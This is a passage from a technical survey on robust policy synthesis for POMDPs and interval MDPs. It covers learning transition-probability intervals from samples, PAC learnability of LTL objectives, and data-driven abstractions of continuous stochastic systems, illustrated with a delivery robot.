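Since no algorithm can find the best policy in general, most practical methods look for a good finite-state controller. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) defines this as a controller with a finite set of memory nodes, where the current node and observation determine the action and the next node. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) notes that finding a deterministic controller with a fixed number of nodes is NP-complete, and therefore decidable. A controller with $n$ nodes corresponds to a memoryless policy on a POMDP with $n$ times as many states.

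Evaluating a given controller is much easier than finding the best one. Combining the controller with an interval robust POMDP gives an interval Markov chain whose states are pairs of a system state and a memory node. Robust dynamic programming on this chain then gives a valid guarantee, whatever method produced the controller. If the unknown probabilities are fixed, the guarantee may be too low, because the analysis lets nature choose different probabilities at different memory nodes.

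Suilen and colleagues list convex optimisation, robust value iteration and recurrent neural networks among the methods for robust POMDPs. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) uses gradient-based search. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) computes policies that maximise the worst-case reward over a finite list of POMDPs, such as models from experts who disagree. It converts the list into a single POMDP in which an opponent picks the initial belief. The multi-environment problem becomes decidable when there is a deadline, and *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows that it is then in PSPACE, as it is for a single POMDP.

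### Robust POMDPs as games

All of these methods for robust POMDPs concern rewards or reachability. In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (August 2026) settled most of the complexity questions for ω-regular specifications, assuming dynamic, rectangular uncertainty and uncertainty sets with a finite, explicit list of corners.

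Latha and colleagues' reduction extends the game of corners to hidden states. The policy sees only observations when it picks an action. If nature also has only partial observations, it chooses a distribution for each state consistent with its own observations, and the actual state determines which one applies. Latha and colleagues also give a reduction in the opposite direction, from games to robust POMDPs. In both reductions, the size of the result grows only linearly with the size of the original model, so every algorithm and impossibility result for the games carries over to robust POMDPs.

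| Specification | Almost-sure, nature sees the state | Almost-sure, nature sees only observations | Is the supremum 1? | Is it at least a given threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Reachability or Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | open | undecidable | undecidable |
| General ω-regular | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

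An algorithm can therefore decide whether a robot with a poor camera has a policy that visits the kitchen infinitely often with probability 1, provided that nature observes everything. No general algorithm can decide whether the robot has a policy that eventually stays in the office forever (FG dropoff) with probability 1. The problem becomes decidable for all ω-regular specifications, in exponential time, only if every possible run must satisfy the specification, including runs with probability 0.

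The two open cases are long-standing problems about games in which neither player sees the full state. Weakening the opponent makes these games harder to analyse, probably because an algorithm then has to track what each player knows.

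## Estimating the probabilities from samples

The uncertainty sets have been given so far, but engineers usually have to build them from records of what the system did. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers watch 1,000 corridor crossings and count 80 slides. The observed frequency is 0.08, but the true slide probability may be lower or higher, so they need an interval that very probably contains it.

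### From counts to intervals

Let $N$ be the number of times the system took action $a$ in state $s$, and $k$ the number of times it then moved to $s'$. If the samples are independent and the true probability $p$ does not change, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the frequency is likely to stray from it:

$$\Pr\big(|k/N-p|\ge c\big)\le 2e^{-2Nc^2}.$$

An interval around $k/N$ with half-width $c=\sqrt{\ln(2/\gamma)/(2N)}$ therefore misses $p$ with probability at most γ.

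Robust synthesis uses all the intervals at once, so they must all be right together. The standard method, as *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* describes it, divides a total error δ equally among the unknown transition probabilities. With 100 of them and δ = 0.05, each interval may fail with probability γ = 0.0005. With 1,000 samples per state and action, the half-width is

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.0005)}{2\cdot 1000}}\approx 0.064.$$

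The probability that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05, whether or not the errors are independent.

| Samples per state and action | 1 transition | 100 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.254 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.064 | 0.080 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.025 |

Accuracy falls only slightly as the model grows, because γ appears inside a logarithm. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many samples.

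The interval for the corridor's slide probability is [0.016, 0.144], so the corridor's guarantee is 0.856. The robot should still take the ramp, whose guarantee is 0.90. If the slide frequency stayed at 0.08, the engineers would need about 10,400 crossings before the corridor had the better guarantee. The loss from planning for the worst case accumulates over longer tasks. Ten successful crossings in a row have probability 0.43 at a slide probability of 0.08, but a guarantee of only 0.21.

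For a given sample size and γ, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of the same width whatever the observed frequency, even though frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less than those near 0.5. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution, so it is narrower near 0 and 1. For 80 slides in 1,000 crossings and the same γ, it is about [0.05, 0.11], which raises the corridor's guarantee to about 0.89 without any new data.

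### What the two probabilities mean

The engineers can now state with 95% confidence that the robot delivers safely via the corridor with probability at least 0.856. The 95% means that if many teams each collected their own samples and built their own intervals, at most about one in twenty would get a model that excludes the true probabilities. The 0.856 refers to chance within a single run, once the policy and the true probabilities are fixed.

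Making more deliveries does not average out the first kind of error. If a team's data are misleading, its policy may succeed only half the time, and will keep doing so until someone notices. Multiplying the two numbers into a single success rate would hide this difference.

If the intervals contain the true model, the computed bounds are valid for every policy and every specification at once. Engineers can therefore choose the policy after seeing the data, or change the formula, without lowering the confidence. The true probabilities are fixed here, but the computation allows them to vary within the intervals during a run, so the guaranteed probability of satisfying the specification may be too low but not too high.

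### Pooling related observations

Estimating a separate interval for each transition wastes data if several transitions depend on the same unknown parameter. If the robot's outward and return crossings have the same slide probability, the engineers can pool 1,000 samples of each and reduce the half-width from 0.064 to about 0.045. This method, called parameter tying, also divides δ among fewer intervals.

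Tying works only when two transitions have exactly the same formula. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* also handles transitions whose formulas differ but share parameters. Its example is a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability of successful communication is $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$, with known coefficients $v_1$ and $v_2$ and unknown channel reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. An interval for this probability at one position therefore restricts both reliabilities.

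Suppose data from one position show that $\theta_1$ lies in [0.7, 0.8], and data from another show that $0.5\,\theta_1+0.5\,\theta_2$ lies in [0.6, 0.7]. Then $\theta_2$ lies in [0.4, 0.7]. This gives an interval for a position that uses only the second channel, even if the rover has never been there. The combined set is not rectangular, and synthesis for such sets is NP-hard in general. The paper therefore encloses it in larger sets for which synthesis is easier. The confidence statement remains valid, but some precision is lost.

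### Transitions that nobody has observed

A transition with probability $p$ fails to appear in $N$ samples with probability $(1-p)^N$. For $p=0.001$ and $N=1000$, this is about 0.37.

In the delivery task, the robot waits in the office after dropping off the parcel. Suppose the engineers record 1,000 steps of waiting and the robot never ends up in the stairwell. If the true probability of this accident is 0, the robot can wait safely forever. If it is 0.001 per step, the robot eventually ends up in the stairwell with probability 1. Because the specification contains G ¬hazard, the probability of satisfying it is 0.90 in the first case and 0 in the second, and the data cannot settle which case holds. A deadline would reduce this difference, since a robot with an accident probability of 0.001 per step stays safe through 100 steps of waiting with probability 0.90.

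A policy's success can also depend on a transition that has not been observed. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, give an example in which the run must visit a target infinitely often. One action achieves this with probability 1/2. The other achieves it with probability 1 if a certain transition has any positive probability, because the attempt can be repeated until the transition occurs, but never succeeds if that probability is 0. Samples that do not include the transition therefore do not establish which action is better.

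Three treatments of unobserved transitions are common, and they lead to different guarantees for the delivery task after 1,000 samples of every action:

| Assumption | Interval for an accident never observed while waiting | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers know that the transition does not exist | 0 | 0.90 |
| Every existing transition has probability at least 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 |
| None | [0, 0.064] | 0 |

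The engineers may already know which transitions are possible. For example, they may know from the building's layout that a robot standing still in the office cannot enter the stairwell. They then use data only to estimate the probabilities of the possible transitions. If they know that a transition exists but the data give it a lower bound of 0, they can replace the 0 with a small ε and use the methods for graph-preserving uncertainty.

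The choice of ε can greatly affect the guarantee. Suppose that at each step a robot fails with probability 0.001 and reaches its goal with a probability known only to be at least ε. The guaranteed probability that it reaches the goal before failing is ε/(ε + 0.001), which is about 0.09 for ε = 0.0001 and 0.01 for ε = 0.00001. The confidence statement holds only if ε is below the true probability.

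**A known minimum probability.** If every existing transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$, enough samples can rule out the missing ones. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, use the bound

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\gamma}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}$$

to decide whether an action has an exit that has not yet appeared. With γ = 0.0005, this takes 757 samples for $p_{\min}=0.01$ and about 7,600 for $p_{\min}=0.001$. A randomised protocol whose coin tosses are written in its program has such a minimum. For a wet floor, it is hard to justify any particular number, and a wrong one gives no warning in the data.

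Every unobserved transition can be kept in the model with the interval [0, 0.064], without knowing which transitions are possible. The result is correct at the stated confidence, but it is often useless for tasks that never end. Because a probability of zero removes a transition, synthesis also needs the game methods that handle this kind of uncertainty.

### Are learned models naturally graph-preserving?

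Bahmani and colleagues argue in their conclusion that interval MDPs from model-based reinforcement learning preserve the graph, because every observed transition has positive probability in the learned model. If they are right, the simpler algorithms and automata for graph-preserving models are enough for learned models.

An observed transition has positive true probability, but its interval may start at 0. With the half-width of 0.064, Hoeffding's lower bound is positive only if the transition occurs more than 64 times in 1,000 samples. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is positive after a single occurrence, but only about 0.00000025. The argument therefore works for observed transitions if a suitable interval is used.

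The conclusion does not address transitions that have not occurred. If a learned model leaves them out, it is graph-preserving by construction, but the confidence statement then covers the true model only if those transitions do not exist. If the model includes them with a lower bound of 0, it is not graph-preserving. The conclusion therefore requires that the graph be known from a source other than the samples. The appendix of the same paper supports this reading, since its theorem on intervals that avoid 0 uses known linear dynamics to determine which transitions exist and uses the samples only to estimate their probabilities.

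### Robust anytime learning

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) presents a learning loop that uses interval MDPs and assumes the graph is known. The loop starts with the interval [0.0001, 0.9999] for every uncertain transition and computes a robust policy with its guarantee. If the guarantee is too low, the learner collects more runs, updates the intervals and computes a new policy. It explores by following the policy that would be best if all the uncertainty turned out favourably, and it samples only on the way to the specification's target states. The user can stop at any time and keep the latest robust policy.

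The paper compares Hoeffding intervals with a Bayesian alternative. Each Bayesian interval $[\underline P,\overline P]$ has a strength, such as 5 to 10, which is the number of imaginary samples behind it. If $k$ of $N$ new samples show the transition and the data agree with the current intervals, the update with strength 10 is

$$\underline P'=\frac{10\,\underline P+k}{10+N},\qquad \overline P'=\frac{10\,\overline P+k}{10+N}.$$

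If the data contradict the current intervals, the update uses the lower strength of 5, so the new samples count for more and an interval can widen again or shift.

After 8 slides in 100 crossings, the Bayesian interval is [0.073, 0.164], while the Hoeffding interval with γ = 0.0005 is [0, 0.284]. The Bayesian interval is narrower but has no confidence level. If the true slide probability is 0.08, the Bayesian interval after a single batch of 1,000 crossings is 0.01 wide and contains the true value only about 40% of the time.

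Suilen and colleagues tested the methods on tasks that included a slippery grid, aircraft collision avoidance and a betting game, with 100 repetitions each. The Bayesian intervals were the first to lead to an optimal policy in every environment. On a chain of 30 states, both kinds of interval recovered from early bad estimates after about 100 runs, while UCRL2, an established reinforcement-learning algorithm adapted for the comparison, needed more than 100,000. Point estimates often overstated how well the policy performed, but the interval methods usually did not.

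The Bayesian method can also follow a changing system if the learner caps the strength. When the researchers swapped the chain's transition probabilities partway through, the Bayesian method was the only one tested that found the optimal policy both before and after the change. They left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because those intervals assume a fixed distribution.

For the confidence statement to hold, the error probability must be divided among the transitions, but the paper's formula, as printed, divides the half-width instead. For 100 transitions, 1,000 samples and the paper's error rate of 0.01, the printed formula gives a half-width of about 0.0005, while the correct division gives 0.07. Stopping "at any time" requires another correction. If a user checks the guarantee after every batch and stops when it looks good, δ must also be divided among the checks, because each one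 is another chance for misleading data.

### Which LTL goals can be learned from finitely many samples

A confidence interval gives a correct lower bound but does not by itself guarantee a policy close to the best possible. A probably approximately correct (PAC) learning algorithm must return a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1−δ, for any ε and δ the user chooses. The number of samples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and may not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

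*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense for all MDPs if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. For example, "avoid the stairwell for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but G ¬hazard, F goal and the delivery task are not.

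The proof for F goal uses two MDPs with the same states. In the first, action 1 moves from the start to the goal with probability $p$, and action 2 moves from the start to a trap with probability $p$. Otherwise, the run stays at the start. The second MDP swaps the two actions. In either MDP, always choosing the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, and always choosing the wrong one never reaches it.

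Until the learner sees a move out of the start, the two actions look identical, and any choice is wrong in at least one of the MDPs. After $N$ samples, the probability of having seen no move is at least $(1-p)^N$. To fail with probability at most δ, the learner needs

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For δ = 0.05, this is 22 samples if $p=0.1$, 2,302 if $p=0.001$ and about 2.3 million if $p=10^{-6}$. No finite number of samples is enough for every $p$. The result holds even if the learner has a simulator that can sample any action in any state.

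Yang and colleagues extend the proof to all other non-finitary formulas by using a run that repeats a pattern forever and whose outcome could still be reversed after any number of repetitions. Every non-finitary formula has such a run. For G ¬hazard, one such run stays safe forever, since an accident is possible after any number of safe steps. They label the two MDPs to match the run, which makes satisfying the formula the same problem as reaching the goal.

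They also ran existing reinforcement-learning algorithms that encode LTL as rewards, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples in the two-action example. For each $p$, the chance of learning a nearly optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but smaller values of $p$ required far more samples. A user who does not know $p$ therefore cannot tell how likely the learner is to have found a nearly optimal policy.

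The guarantees from confidence intervals still hold despite the theorem. With lower bounds of zero on the transition probabilities, engineers get a correct lower bound on the success probability after any number of samples. But they cannot know in advance how many samples will make that bound useful, and it may stay at 0.

### What later algorithms assume

To get around the theorem, an algorithm needs extra information about the model. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, note that earlier algorithms required the transition graph, the minimum transition probability or a simulator. Their algorithm, ω-PAC, learns from ordinary runs and needs a bound on the recurrence time $T$. $T$ is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1−ε, a run has made at least two visits to every state in some set that it can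 never leave. The bound must hold for every memoryless deterministic policy on the product model.

ω-PAC works as follows:

1. Treat a state and action as known once the learner has sampled them $k$ times. Pretend that every unknown pair leads to certain success.
2. Compute an optimal policy for this optimistic model and follow it for $T$ steps from the starting state.
3. Update the counts and repeat. Stop when every action is known in all the states that the policy can reach within $T$ steps.

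Optimism drives exploration by leading the policy to try unknown pairs until the data show their actual effects. With a suitable $k$, the final policy is within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1−δ.

The required $k$ is large. In one test, a robot on a small grid had to visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, with $T=19$, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. The formula then requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair and guarantees only that the policy is within 0.30 of the optimum. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal. They conclude that the bound may be larger than necessary.

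A known minimum transition probability also gives a bound on $T$, but a very loose one. On this grid that minimum is 0.2, and the general formula gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps.

Wagner and colleagues come close to the smallest possible number of samples for visiting a target infinitely often. Given a simulator, their algorithm needs about

$$\frac1p+\frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples per state and action, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $p$ is a lower bound on the transition probabilities inside end components, and $B$ bounds the expected time before a run settles into states that it keeps revisiting. The term $1/p$ pays for finding the end components, and $B/\varepsilon^2$ for estimating how likely the run is to reach them. For $p=0.001$, $B=10$ and ε = 0.05, the terms are 1,000 and 4,000. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the $1/p$ term, which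 is the price of finding transitions that have not yet appeared.

If no lower bound on the transition probabilities is known, an algorithm can guess one and keep lowering it. Palasamudram and colleagues do this for reachability. In stage $k$ they set the minimum probability, the allowed error and the allowed failure probability all to $1/2^k$, collect enough runs for these values and compute a policy. Once $1/2^k$ is below the true minimum probability, each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Once it is also below the gap in value between the best policy and the next best, any policy within the allowed error of the optimum is optimal. The failure probabilities of all stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages return a suboptimal policy.

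On nine standard benchmarks, the policies settled at stage 2 in the median case. For a model with five states and two actions whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1, the paper's worst-case bound on the gap between policies would require about 97 stages. On one benchmark, which models philosophers sharing forks, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the computed upper and lower bounds on its success began to converge only around stage 16. The algorithm doesn't indicate when the last wrong stage has passed, so a policy taken from it after any finite time has no guaranteed probability unless someone supplies a bound on the unknown transitions.

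## Reducing continuous systems to interval models

The delivery robot has so far had only four states, but a real robot's position, heading and speed vary continuously and are affected by noise. The algorithms above need a finite model, so engineers divide the space of positions, headings and speeds into cells and build an interval MDP, called an abstraction, with one state per cell. Each interval must cover the transition probabilities from every point in the cell. They then solve the interval MDP and run its policy on the real robot by looking up which cell the robot is in.

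### A robot on a line

Suppose a robot moves along a line, and its next position is $x+1+w$, where the noise $w$ is uniform on [−0.5, 0.5]. The cells have width 1. From a position $x$ in the cell [0, 1), the next position is uniform on $[x+0.5,\ x+1.5]$, so the probabilities depend on $x$:

| Position | Stays in [0, 1) | Moves to [1, 2) | Overshoots to [2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
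| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| just below 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interval for the whole cell | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] |

The engineers know the motion and the noise exactly, but the transition probabilities in their finite model are uncertain. This uncertainty comes only from the size of the cell, which groups points that behave differently. The grouping also makes two lower bounds 0, so the uncertainty is not graph-preserving.

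Suppose the robot has to be in [1, 2) at some step. It never moves backwards, so it fails if it overshoots. From position 0 it succeeds with probability 0.875, because a robot that stays in the first cell gets a second attempt. From just below 1, the probability is 0.5. The interval model gives a guarantee of 0.5 for the whole first cell.

The loss can be much larger. If the robot is slower and its next position is $x+0.5+w$, it stays in the cell with probability $1-x$ and leaves with probability $x$. Both intervals are then [0, 1], so nature can keep the robot in the cell forever, and the guaranteed probability of ever leaving is 0. The real robot leaves with probability 1, since it advances by 0.5 per step on average and never moves back. With cells of width 0.5, the upper bound on the probability of staying in a cell falls to 0.5, and the guaranteed probability of leaving [0, 1) rises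 from 0 to 1.

### When the guarantee holds for the real system

Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, give a condition that covers specifications in general. For every cell $c$, action $a$ and next cell $c'$, the interval must satisfy

$$\underline P(c,a,c')\ \le\ \Pr(\text{next position in } c' \mid x,a)\ \le\ \overline P(c,a,c')\qquad\text{for every } x \text{ in } c.$$

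All points in a cell must also have the same labels, and the real controller must apply the input that the action prescribes. The real system then satisfies the specification with at least the guaranteed probability.

The proof constructs a strategy for nature that imitates the real system. Given the cells visited so far, the robot could be at any of several positions, each with its own distribution over next cells. Nature picks the average of these distributions, which also lies within the intervals. The guarantee is the minimum over all of nature's strategies, so it cannot exceed the probability that this strategy produces.

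The interval model can imitate the continuous system only if nature may choose new transition probabilities at every visit to a cell, because the robot enters the cell at a different point each time. A correct guarantee therefore requires dynamic uncertainty here, even though that assumption made guarantees needlessly low when the unknown probabilities were fixed.

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that meets the condition on labels by adding grid lines along the edges of every labelled region, so that no cell lies partly inside a stairwell. The tool covers only a bounded part of the space with cells. It treats everything outside as one extra state and counts a run that enters that state as a failure. If Gaussian noise acts on the position at every step, the real robot eventually leaves any bounded region with probability 1. "Stay inside forever" then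 has probability 0 under every policy, so engineers have to give such a task a deadline.

### Known motion and sampled noise

In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) assume that the engineers know a linear model of the motion,

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+q_k+w_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the control input and $q_k$ a known disturbance. The noise $w_k$ is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution, which nobody knows.

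An action in their interval model is a target point $d$ instead of a fixed input. The controller computes the input that would take the system from its current position to $d$ if there were no noise. The next position is therefore $d+w_k$ from every point of the cell, so the size of the cell does not widen the intervals. If the robot on the line could choose its step length, it could aim for 1.5 from anywhere in [0, 1) and would land in [1, 2) with probability 1.

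This requires a lot of control over the system. An action is available in a cell only if every point in the cell has a permitted input that leads to $d$, and the system must have as many independent controls as coordinates. A drone controlled only through its acceleration has one control but two coordinates, position and speed, along each axis. Badings and colleagues treat two of its time steps as one, which gives two controls per axis.

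Only the noise distribution is left to estimate. The engineers shift $N$ recorded noise values to the target point and count how many land in each cell. The scenario approach, a theory of optimisation over random samples, turns each count into an interval for the probability of landing in that cell. The lower bound comes from shrinking the cell around its centre as far as possible without losing any of the samples inside it. The shrunken copy lies within the cell, so a lower bound on the probability of landing in the copy also holds for the cell. Stretching the cell until it reaches the nearest sample outside gives an upper bound in the same way. The resulting interval depends only on the count, so the engineers don't have to carry out the optimisation. The interval is much narrower than Hoeffding's when the frequency is near 0 or 1, and slightly wider when it is near one half.

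In the largest test, a satellite must dock with another within 16 time steps while avoiding a third. Its six-dimensional state space was divided into 158,125 cells with one target point each. With 3,200 noise samples, the interval MDP had 339 million transitions. A transition's probability depends only on the offset between the target point and the next cell, so at most 6.4 million different intervals must all contain their true probabilities. For a total confidence of 0.95, each interval may miss its true probability with probability $7.9\times10^{-9}$. The guaranteed probability of docking safely was 0.56, compared with 0.74 in simulations.

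A drone in turbulence, also with six coordinates, needed 25,515 cells. Its guarantee reached the required 0.75 with 3,200 samples or more. With point estimates instead of intervals, the drone did much worse in simulation than the model had predicted.

Badings and colleagues (2023) set the probability of reaching a cell to 0 if no sample lands in it. As with other unobserved transitions, the stated confidence then holds only if the system cannot reach that cell. Their algorithm also reports that a task is unsatisfiable if no policy achieves the required probability even under the most favourable transition probabilities in the intervals. This result applies only to policies on the chosen grid, since smaller cells make more actions available.

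### Unknown motion with a known Lipschitz constant

Nazeri and colleagues replace the model of the motion with recorded transitions and an upper bound $L$ on the motion's Lipschitz constant. Each transition consists of a starting point $x$, an input and a next point $x^+$; the noise does not need to be recorded. The bound means that, under the same input and noise, two points at distance $r$ move to points at most $Lr$ apart.

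One recorded transition then carries information about the whole cell. From any other point of the cell, the same noise would have led to a point within distance $Lr$ of $x^+$, where $r$ is now the distance from $x$ to the farthest point of the cell. The method draws a ball of radius $Lr$ around every recorded $x^+$. For each target cell, it counts the balls that fit inside the cell to get the lower bound and those that touch it to get the upper bound. The Clopper–Pearson formula turns the two counts into an interval.

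The robot on the line, with $L=1$, shows how conservative this method can be. If all the samples start at the centre of [0, 1), each ball has radius 0.5 and is as wide as the target cell, so it almost never fits inside. The lower bound on the probability of moving to [1, 2) is therefore 0 even with unlimited data, while the true minimum is 0.5. Half the balls touch [0, 1) and half touch [2, 3), so the intervals allow all the probability to be split between staying and overshooting, and the guarantee for reaching [1, 2) drops to 0.

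Splitting the cell into two halves and sampling at 0.25 and 0.75 reduces the radius to 0.25. For each half of the cell, 50% of the balls now fit inside [1, 2). The smaller of the two lower bounds applies to the whole cell, and with unlimited data it is 0.5. Nazeri and colleagues call such pieces voxels. Voxels do not become states of the model, so they tighten the intervals without making the model larger. They also let one action use different inputs in different parts of a cell.

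They tested the method on a car that has to reach a parking space through a maze. They divided the car's two-dimensional position space into 144 cells of nine voxels each and used 200 million recorded transitions, about 1,275 for each pair of voxel and input. The finished model had only 8,199 transitions and took 72 minutes to build. The guarantees were vacuous with one voxel per cell, as in the example on the line, but informative with four or nine. Nine voxels gave tighter intervals than four.

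Their stated confidence of 0.95 is too high for the error probabilities they use. They let each interval fail with probability 0.05/10,000 and rely on the model having fewer than 10,000 transitions. But each transition combines nine voxel intervals, so adding up all their error probabilities leaves a confidence of only about 0.63. Smaller error probabilities would fix this and widen the intervals only slightly.

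*DARSY* turns the method into a general tool that needs only a simulator and a Lipschitz bound. It accepts formulas in syntactically co-safe LTL, a fragment in which every run that satisfies a formula has a finite prefix that guarantees satisfaction. The fragment includes F(pickup ∧ F dropoff), but it includes G ¬hazard only with a deadline. The task on the product model is then a reachability problem, so value iteration from below gives a valid guarantee whether or not the intervals have lower bounds of 0.

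The tool also accounts for cells that no sample has reached, rather than assigning them probability 0. It uses a first batch of samples to find which cells an action is likely to lead to, and an independent second batch to compute probability intervals for those cells. It then computes an upper bound on the probability of landing anywhere else and assigns that probability to the failure state.

The table shows guarantees for five of the tool's 13 benchmarks, all with 99.9% confidence. The sample sizes are per state and action.

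| System | Dimensions | States | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle that must dry off on a carpet if it gets wet | 2 | 901 | 0.474 | 0.937 | 0.993 |
| Car that must climb a steep hill | 2 | 250,501 | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 |
| Vehicle avoiding obstacles | 3 | 127,501 | 0.356 | 0.918 | 0.991 |
| Room temperatures within limits | 4 | 20,737 | 0.617 | 0.958 | 0.995 |
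| Pendulum with Gaussian noise | 2 | 40,201 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 |

The policies often performed much better than their guarantees. With 10,000 samples, the car climbed the hill in all 1,000 simulated runs, and the pendulum reached its goal in 96.7% of them although its guaranteed probability of doing so was 0.

The pendulum's guarantee is low largely because each action has many possible next cells, and the upper bounds on their probabilities add up. With 10,000 samples and the error divided among some 24 million intervals, a cell that no ball touches still has an upper bound of about 0.0025. An action has nearly 200 possible next cells on average. If a hundred of them are untouched, nature can move a quarter of the probability into them at every step.

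*DARSY* therefore offers a second layer of intervals, which bound the probability of landing in a block of neighbouring cells. A block of nine untouched cells has an upper bound of 0.0025 in total, instead of 0.0025 for each cell. A ball that crosses the border between two cells of the same block can also count towards the block's lower bound. With 100,000 samples, the second layer raised the pendulum's guarantee from 0.622 to 0.743, and that of a one-dimensional temperature task from 0 to 0.738. It changed the guarantee by at most a few percentage points on most of the other benchmarks. In some cases it lowered the guarantee slightly, because the extra intervals take a share of the permitted error.

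*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) also assumes that the noise stays within a known range. Each observation then bounds the motion itself from above and below at the observed point and, through the Lipschitz constant, at every other point.

### Estimating the transition density

A Lipschitz constant may be as hard to obtain as a model of the motion. In *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, Zhang and Soudjani (2025) estimate both from data. They estimate the density of the next position given the current one by placing a small Gaussian bump on each recorded transition and adding the bumps up. Integrating this density over a cell gives the probability of moving there. The steepness of the estimated density gives a Lipschitz constant for the density, which determines how small the cells must be.

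The noise may have any distribution that makes the density smooth enough, including a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance. In the running example, a two-dimensional switch with two stable states must reach one region within a fixed number of steps while avoiding another.

For $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, the error shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/(3+d)}$. Halving it takes 32 times as many samples in two dimensions and 512 times as many in six, while halving the width of a single interval from Hoeffding's inequality takes four times as many. The error bounds are also asymptotic because they leave out terms that vanish only as $n$ grows, and they depend on bounds for the second and third derivatives of the unknown density. For a given data set, they therefore don't provide the kind of guarantee that a confidence interval does.

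| Method | Known in advance | Estimated from samples | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario approach | linear motion | noise distribution | at a finite sample size, if cells without samples are unreachable |
| Lipschitz method | bound on the Lipschitz constant of the motion | effect of motion and noise together | at a finite sample size |
| Density estimation | smoothness of the transition density | the density and its Lipschitz constant | in the limit of many samples |

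### Uncertain parameters together with noise

The noise in a vehicle's dynamics may be well understood while a parameter such as the drag coefficient is known only to lie in a range. In this case, researchers transfer guarantees between models using simulation relations, which define precisely when one model can reproduce the behaviour of another.

A probabilistic simulation relation pairs real states with abstract ones. Paired states must have the same labels. For every abstract action, there must be a real input such that the two next states can be drawn jointly, each with its correct distribution, and always form a pair. For example, if the relation pairs each number with its absolute value, it matches the uniform distribution on [−1, 1] with the one on [0, 1]. Every abstract policy then has a real counterpart with the same probability of satisfying any specification. The target-point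 method of Badings and colleagues (2023) achieves this before any sampling, because all points of a cell have the same distribution over next cells. The robot with a fixed step length does not have this property, since no single distribution matches both position 0 and position 0.5.

Approximate simulation relations, which Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate developed for general MDPs in 2017, tolerate small mismatches. The outputs of paired states may differ by up to ε, and the next states may fail to form a pair with probability up to δ. Over $k$ steps, the chance of at least one failure is at most $1-(1-\delta)^k$. This bound is 0.095 for δ = 0.001 and 100 steps, but for a task without a deadline it grows to 1 and becomes uninformative. Interval models avoid this accumulating error by treating the mismatch as part of nature's choice of transition probabilities.

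Badings and Abate (2025), in *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, define the relation that justifies this. Let $x$ be a real state paired with the cell $c$. The condition has four alternating steps:

$$\forall a\ \ \exists u\ \ \forall v\ \ \exists v'\,:\ \text{the next states from } (x,u,v) \text{ and } (c,a,v') \text{ can be matched.}$$

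For every abstract action $a$ there is a real input $u$ such that, for any value $v$ of the unknown parameter, some choice $v'$ by nature in the abstraction produces a matching distribution. The real system under the translated policy then satisfies any specification with at least the probability guaranteed by the abstraction. This probability is taken over the noise, assuming the worst-case value of the parameter.

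In practice, engineers take the minimum and maximum over all parameter values and all points of the cell. If the step length of the robot on the line is known only to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the interval for the next cell widens from [0.5, 1] to [0.4, 1], and the intervals for staying and overshooting each widen from [0, 0.5] to [0, 0.6]. The guarantee for reaching [1, 2) falls from 0.5 to 0.4. As with other fixed unknowns, the lower guarantee may be too pessimistic.

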